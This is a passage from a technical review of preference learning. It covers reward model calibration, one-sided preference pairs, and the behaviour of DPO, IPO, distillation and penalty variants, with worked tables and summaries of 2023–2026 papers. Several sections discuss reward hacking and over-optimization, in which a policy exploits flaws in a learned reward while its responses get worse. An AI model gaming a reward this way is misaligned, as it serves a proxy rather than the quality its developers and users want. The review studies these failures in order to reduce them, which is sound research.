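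They also tried a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between rewards once it reaches a fixed value. It beat the ordinary loss only occasionally, which suggests that large gaps were not the whole problem, since otherwise it should have worked at least as well as the penalty. A loss that pushed the rewards further apart did consistently worse than the ordinary one. Dividing each gap by the size of the rewards, which removes most of the information about magnitude, did worse in every test.

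### Testing whether the gaps are right

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that people prefer the predicted response in 80 per cent of the pairs for which it predicts .80. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency in each bin, and average the differences.

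Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, reveals nothing about calibration. Suppose a reward model orders 80 of 100 test pairs correctly and gives every pair the same gap in favour of the response that it prefers:

| Gap | Accuracy | Predicted probability | Calibration error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | .80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 80% | .88 | .08 | 0.53 |
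| 5 | 80% | .993 | .19 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 80% | .99995 | .20 | 2.00 |

The accuracy is the same in every row, although the last gap is seven times too large. The calibration error barely increases between a gap of 5 and a gap of 10, because the predicted probability is almost 1 at both, while the average loss doubles. A rising test loss, such as Zhu and colleagues found, is therefore a better warning of extreme gaps than accuracy or calibration error.

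Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Accuracy and calibration were strongly but imperfectly correlated, so accuracy is a rough guide to calibration among existing models. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, perhaps because one small mistake there can make an otherwise good response worthless. The test didn't examine lopsided pairs separately.

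Some tests rescale the gaps before measuring calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution with a scale of exactly 1. *WildReward* (2026), whose model learns from ordinary conversations with users, drops this assumption when testing calibration and predicts σ(a · gap + b). With a and b fitted to half of the normal pairs in RM-Bench, the calibration error on the other half was 2.76 per cent. This is good evidence that larger gaps go with more reliable rankings, but not that the original gaps were the right size, because the fit had already corrected their overall scale. A single slope also can't correct a model that exaggerates the importance of length but not of accuracy.

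The order in which researchers store each pair also affects calibration plots. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests reward learning on control tasks, the preferred item always comes second, so every label is 1 and the plots cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* includes each test pair in both orders, with opposite labels. It also counts confident errors, where a model ranks a pair wrongly and its ranges for the two rewards don't overlap. Of the choices it compares, model size and initial weights affected performance most.

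A test with one label per pair can check only averages. If people choose the predicted response in 80 of 100 pairs, each pair may have a true proportion of .80, or 80 pairs may be clear cases that the model gets right and 20 may be clear cases that it gets wrong. Repeated labels for each pair would distinguish these possibilities. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related point that temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a fitted constant, usually targets a single correct label and so assumes that people never disagree. The paper's tests use pictures with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100 each, but preference datasets rarely have that many labels per pair.

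Tests on unfamiliar responses more often measure ranking than calibration. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, using another reward model's scores as the ground truth. The rank correlation with those scores was .705 on new prompts and .587 when the responses also came from four new language models. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrote inputs in ways that should not affect a response's quality and found that leading reward models did substantially worse. Training a model to give similar scores to paraphrases made it more robust to other kinds of change as well. Both results show that reward models are less reliable outside their training data, but not whether they are also overconfident there.

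### Overconfidence and over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a policy continues to earn more of the learned reward while its responses get worse. Oversized gaps can cause it. A common way to train a policy is to maximize reward while penalizing distance from the original policy. As Zhu and colleagues show, the best policy then satisfies

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λ · reward)

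where λ, unrelated to Hong and colleagues' penalty, sets how strongly the policy follows the reward. Suppose that λ is 1, the original policy writes a certain strange response once in a million times, and every other response has a reward of 0. If the strange response has a reward of 3, it remains very rare. If extrapolation gives it a reward of 20, the new policy writes it 99.8 per cent of the time. The reward model ranks the responses identically in the two cases, but the policies are completely different.

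*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that transforming Bradley–Terry rewards before training the policy reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. This result fits the explanation that the size of the rewards matters. The paper's experiments used a reward model with 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

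But policies can also exploit a reward model whose gaps are moderate. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Dividing every reward by ten wouldn't change the pick. If picking from more responses leads to worse results, the reward model must be ranking some responses incorrectly, for example by scoring long ones too high. One-sided labels can contribute to these errors by putting too much weight on the wrong feature, but correcting the scale afterwards won't remove the errors.

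Most of the evidence for the remedies doesn't separate the two problems. Hong and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and policy quality, but not calibration. Zhu and colleagues come closer, because their test loss directly penalizes confident mistakes and the method that lowered it also produced a better policy. They attribute both overfitting and over-optimization to random variation in the labels, but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

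More labels of the same kind would not remove such biases. When preferences depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the fitted scores can rank responses by how often they win rather than by their average value. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) extends this earlier result to models that predict events, and finds that their scores reflect how often an outcome wins a comparison rather than how often it occurs.

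*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes another bias, which arises because some people compare responses more carefully than others. Less attention means a larger noise scale, as with Anna and Ben. The steepness of the curve that relates gaps to choices varied sixfold between evaluators, so for a gap of 1, one person might pick the better response 62 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. A model that treats their labels alike will get the gaps wrong even with unlimited data, and before anyone trains a policy on it.

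## 2023 to 2026: training a policy directly on one-sided preferences

Developers can also train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so there is still no finite gap that best fits a one-sided pair. But DPO computes the gap from the policy's own probabilities, so the gap is infinite only if the policy never writes the rejected response.

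### Replacing the reward with a log ratio

When developers do use a reward model, they usually train the policy to maximize

average reward − β · KL(policy, reference)

The reference policy is the model as it was before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved away from it. It is the average of ln(π(y)/ref(y)) over the new policy's responses, where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to response y. A larger β makes moving away more costly. The best policy has the form given earlier, with 1/β in place of λ:

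π(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z is impractical because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( π(y)/ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. For a chosen response a and a rejected response b,

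gap = β · [ ln( π(a)/ref(a) ) − ln( π(b)/ref(b) ) ]

The part in square brackets is the log-ratio gap. DPO minimizes −ln σ(gap), the same loss as for a reward model. Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a force of β · σ(−gap). As before, the force shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the factor σ(−gap) could make the language model degenerate.

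### When one response always wins

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that the reference policy writes each half the time. The reference probabilities cancel, so the gap is β · ln(π(A)/π(B)). If 80 per cent of people prefer A, the best gap is ln 4, or 1.39 logits, and the trained policy should write A 4^(1/β) times as often as B. If everyone prefers A, the best gap is infinite. The table shows how often the best policy writes A:

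| β | 80% of people prefer A | Everyone prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .999999 | 1 |
| 1 | .80 | 1 |
| 10 | .53 | 1 |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference when people disagree, but has no effect when they are unanimous. In the two-response example, moving all the probability to A incurs a penalty of β · ln 2, which is finite however large β is and so can't outweigh an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this failure in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first posted in October 2023.

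They add that a true preference of .8 for A over B can easily look like 1 in a small sample. If the pair has only one label, there is a one-in-five chance that it favours B, in which case the DPO optimum is a policy that never writes A.

A separate reward model has the same problem in theory. In practice, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, developers regularize the reward model, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still works when they train the policy. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. The two methods have the same optimum if finite rewards minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, but no finite rewards do so when the data are one-sided.

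### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the failure to the logit. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO maximizes the average logit of the probability that people prefer the policy's response, minus the KL penalty. Raising that probability from .99 to .999 adds 2.3 to the logit, while raising it from .5 to .6 adds only 0.41.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the average probability itself. The same two improvements then count for .009 and .1, and no response can ever score above 1. With τ as the weight of the penalty, the loss for a labelled pair is proportional to

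( log-ratio gap − 1/(2τ) )²

For a one-sided pair, the loss is smallest when the log-ratio gap is 1/(2τ). If a share p of the labels favours A, the best log-ratio gap is (2p − 1)/(2τ). In the two-response example, the policy would write A this often:

| τ | 80% of people prefer A | Everyone prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .95 | .993 |
| 1 | .57 | .62 |
| 10 | .507 | .512 |

The penalty now works in both columns, but τ alone sets the gap for a unanimous pair. The gap is the same whether there is one label or a thousand unanimous ones, and whether the preference is slight or overwhelming. IPO is similar in this respect to the chess federation's rule that a perfect score always means 800 points.

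IPO handles single labels better than a logit does. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, one label sets the log-ratio gap at 1/(2τ) four times in five and at −1/(2τ) once in five. The average is 0.6/(2τ), which is the gap IPO would set from the full 80 to 20 split. Errors in single labels can therefore cancel out over many similar pairs.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on small artificial problems. In one, response a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, once each. They trained for 18,000 steps, repeated each run ten times, and found that DPO always put all the probability on a, whatever the value of τ. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when τ was large. The IPO loss is Mosteller's least-squares problem with every label treated as a distance of 1/(2τ), so averaging columns gives the solution. With τ at 1 and an even reference policy, the policy that minimises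 the IPO loss produces a, b and c about 45, 32 and 23 per cent of the time.

Another experiment included a response that never wins, which is common when there are many responses and few comparisons. DPO reduced its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO reduced it gradually. But the dataset printed in the paper has no comparisons involving this response, and without one neither loss depends on its probability. The actual run presumably included at least one comparison that the response lost.

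In a third experiment with four responses, the fourth beat each of the others 75 per cent of the time, and the first beat the second 99 per cent of the time. With τ set to 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99 per cent preference. But if all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, so it would also rank the fourth highest. DPO's different result may have come from how they sampled the pairs.

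These experiments confirm the formulas' predictions on small problems. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

With the squared loss, adding a label that agrees with the others can also shrink the distance between two items, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If the data contain only the labels a over b and b over c, IPO separates a and c by 1/τ. Adding the label a over c reduces that distance to 2/(3τ), because the loss pulls every labelled pair towards the same gap.

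### Policies that favour responses nobody has compared

The two-response example leaves out most of what a language model could write. Fisch and colleagues assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can change each response's probability separately. They prove that the DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen ones' stay above zero. The rest of the probability can go to any other responses, including ones that appear in no pair.

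Take one labelled pair whose responses are equally probable under the reference policy:

| Policy | Chosen response | Rejected response | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.09% | 9.91% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.8999% |

Both policies make the chosen response 1,000 times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. But Policy 2 almost never writes the chosen response.

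IPO doesn't solve this part of the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, only two of which are compared, where infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss. Their proof of a unique solution requires the comparisons to cover every response the policy can produce.

In a real network, shared parameters determine where the spare probability goes. Fisch and colleagues study this with a simple policy that picks each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary has four words, all equally probable at first. The chosen response is "good clear answer" and the rejected one is "bad clear answer". The two shared words cancel in the loss, so training only pushes "good" up and "bad" down. By the time the chosen response is about 3,000 times as probable as the rejected one, its own probability has fallen from 1.6 per cent to 0.03 per cent, and the policy now generates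 "good good good" 90 per cent of the time.

A language model takes word order into account, so it doesn't have to fail this way. But the example shows how the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, which other researchers had seen in real training.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a related theorem by Song and colleagues. To be guaranteed to find the best policy, methods such as DPO and IPO need comparisons that cover whatever any policy might write, while methods that collect new responses from the policy during training need coverage only of what the best policy writes. One hybrid method keeps the DPO loss for the labelled pairs and calculates a KL penalty on newly written responses, which penalizes moving probability to unseen responses.

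### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' own remedy brings the reward model back. They train one on the comparisons and then train the policy to reproduce its gaps, using the loss

( reward model's gap − β · log-ratio gap )²

If the reward model scores two responses 3 logits apart and β is 1, the best log-ratio gap is 3. This step needs no labels, so developers can also apply it to pairs nobody has compared. IPO is the special case where every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0.

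A reward model's gap can vary from pair to pair, unlike IPO's fixed target. But that model learns from the same one-sided labels, so distillation only moves the problem to the reward model, where the usual remedies are easier to apply.

A single reward model may be badly wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also use several. They want a policy that improves on the reference even according to the least favourable reward model. They prove that, among the best policies for each reward model in the set, this one is closest to the reference. In training, they match the policy to whichever reward model it fits best and penalise it for moving away from the reference.

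Fisch and colleagues ran their main experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled every pair using an oracle, a reward model trained on human preferences, so that its scores could later stand for true quality. Under these labels, the longer summary won in 61 per cent of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. For the version with several reward models, they trained five on subsets with different length biases.

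They started all policies from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, trained them for 10,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, and tuned β or τ for each method. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling all five reward models together generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time, distilling a single reward model did best.

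On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where they introduced no bias, the differences were small. According to a Gemini model acting as judge, the results were:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| One reward model against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Five reward models against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
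| One reward model against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Five reward models against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Distillation clearly helped when the training data had a misleading length bias. This is weaker evidence that it helps with infinite gaps, because the experiment varied the bias and not the number of labels per pair. Much of the benefit of using five reward models may have come from their different biases. When the training data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on a subset that favoured long ones.

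### Stronger penalties

Changing the penalty is another option. Raheja and Pochhi describe a family of divergences that could replace the usual KL. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cites a method that uses one of them, chi-squared preference optimization. The table shows the cost, before multiplying by β, of moving all the probability to one response:

| Penalty | Reference probability of one half | Reference probability of one in a million |
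|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Usual KL | 0.69 | 13.8 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 999,999 |
| KL with the two policies swapped | infinite | infinite |

A chi-squared penalty is far stronger than the usual KL penalty against a response that the reference policy almost never writes. The two penalties barely differ when both responses in a pair are ordinary, and an infinite reward gap would still outweigh the chi-squared penalty.

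The swapped KL averages over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes infinite if the new policy gives any of them zero probability. Fisch and colleagues added this penalty to DPO. In the two-response example with β at 1 and a penalty weight of .01, the best policy produces A 99.5 per cent of the time instead of always. The optimum is now finite, but as with IPO, the settings determine it rather than the labels. In the summary experiment, this version did no better than the methods that used distillation.

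### Ties and per-pair penalties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses pairs that annotators consider equal. In the threshold model described earlier, with a threshold of 1 logit, nine labels for A and one "equal" give a best-fitting gap of 3.2 logits, while ten labels for A still give an infinite gap. A tie therefore limits the gap only for its own pair and for pairs that share features with that pair.

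*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own penalty β. Three language models rated how large the difference between the two responses was and how confident they were about it. The product of the two ratings determined β, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.3 and was highest for large, clear differences. The loss is otherwise ordinary DPO, so only an infinite gap minimizes it on a one-sided pair.

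A larger β also strengthens the push from a pair early in training and weakens it later. At the start, a pair with a β of 0.3 gets ten times the push of a pair with a β of 0.03. That push fades faster, however, and once both log-ratio gaps exceed about 10.4, the pair with the smaller β gets the stronger push. If both pairs reach a reward gap of 2 logits, the log-ratio gap is 6.7 for the pair with the larger β and 67 for the other. With enough training, the policy would therefore move furthest on the pairs with the smallest β, which are the ones the judges considered least clear.

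He and colleagues trained four models on 59,960 pairs and measured how often each won in AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for response length:

| Model | Before training | DPO, best of three β values | Default per-pair schedule | Best per-pair schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68% | 32.57% | not run | 31.23% |
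| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The best schedule beat DPO on two models, by 0.10 and 1.07 percentage points. However, He and colleagues chose it by its score on this same test, from more candidates than the three β values they tried for DPO. The default schedule, which wasn't chosen this way, scored slightly below DPO on all three models where they ran it. Judging the size of each difference may still be useful, but these results don't show that using it to set β improves on a well-chosen single value.

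### When a wrong answer should always lose

In mathematics, a correct answer should beat a wrong one every time, so the true proportion is 1 and more labels would never produce an exception. The policy should stop writing wrong answers, so an infinite gap between the two isn't itself a mistake, even though a proportion of 1 looks like the worst case for DPO. The danger is that training also suppresses correct solutions.

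Choi and colleagues (2025) examine this danger in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem often share most of their steps. Lowering the probability of the incorrect one can therefore lower the probability of steps that the correct one needs, a problem known as gradient entanglement. They found that the updates from preferred and rejected responses conflicted much more on mathematics problems than on film reviews or ordinary conversations. On mathematics, the rejected solutions also produced the larger gradients.

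The method reduces the push against a wrong solution before its probability has fallen far. It extrapolates the change from the reference policy to the current one and weights each update by the forecast probability. Suppose training has lowered the probability of a wrong step from .8 to .6 and raised that of the only alternative from .2 to .4. With the extrapolation strength used for one model, the forecast for the wrong step is .17, so the update gets a weight of .17 instead of .6.

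Oh and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each training problem and marked each correct or incorrect. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The plain method weights updates by the current probability instead of the forecast.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Plain method | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75% | 47.85% | 46.26% | 51.77% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56% | 45.58% | 47.38% | 49.39% |
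| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63% | 29.66% | 29.67% | 30.86% |

DPO didn't reduce average accuracy on any of the three models, even though the preferences were completely one-sided. It raised accuracy by 9 points on one model and barely changed it on another. The version with the forecast did better on all three, which fits the explanation that shared steps were limiting the other methods. With prolonged training, the plain method's accuracy on the Llama model suddenly collapsed, while the version with the forecast remained stable.

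### How close training comes to the limit

An infinite optimum matters less if training stops long before reaching it. Fisch and colleagues note that β can slow the policy's progress but not change its destination. How much it slows progress depends strongly on its size. The table returns to the two-response example, with one label for A and a step size of one tenth. It shows how often the policy writes A:

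| β | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .988 | over .999999 |
| 1 | .990 | .99999 |
| 10 | .72 | .83 |

With β at 10, the policy would take about nine billion billion steps to reach .99. A large β therefore restrains a policy trained by plain gradient descent for a realistic time, although it doesn't change the optimum. The restraint is weaker with Adam, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used, because Adam enlarges the steps as the gradients shrink.

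Long responses make large gaps easier to reach, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of .99 requires a log-ratio gap of 46. If both responses have 200 tokens, the policy could reach that gap by making each token of the rejected response 11 per cent less probable and each token of the chosen one 12 per cent more probable. The rejected response as a whole would then be about ten billion times less probable than before. A tiny probability for one long response therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy is degenerate.

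Shared parameters can limit the gaps too, as they do in a reward model. Fisch and colleagues doubt this is enough, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and a policy can have billions of parameters. They expect the policy to degenerate on typical datasets unless developers add regularization beyond β. But their proof assumes completely separate pairs, and they use it to infer how real training behaves without measuring how large the gaps became.

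The benchmark results suggest that DPO training often stops at a useful point. DPO improved all four of He and colleagues' models, raising Mistral-7B's score from 13.68 to 32.57 per cent. But He and colleagues chose the β that scored best on the test, and Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose β and decide which version of each policy to keep. Such choices tend to discard the runs that have gone too far. A policy can also score well by writing good responses while greatly overstating how much people prefer them.
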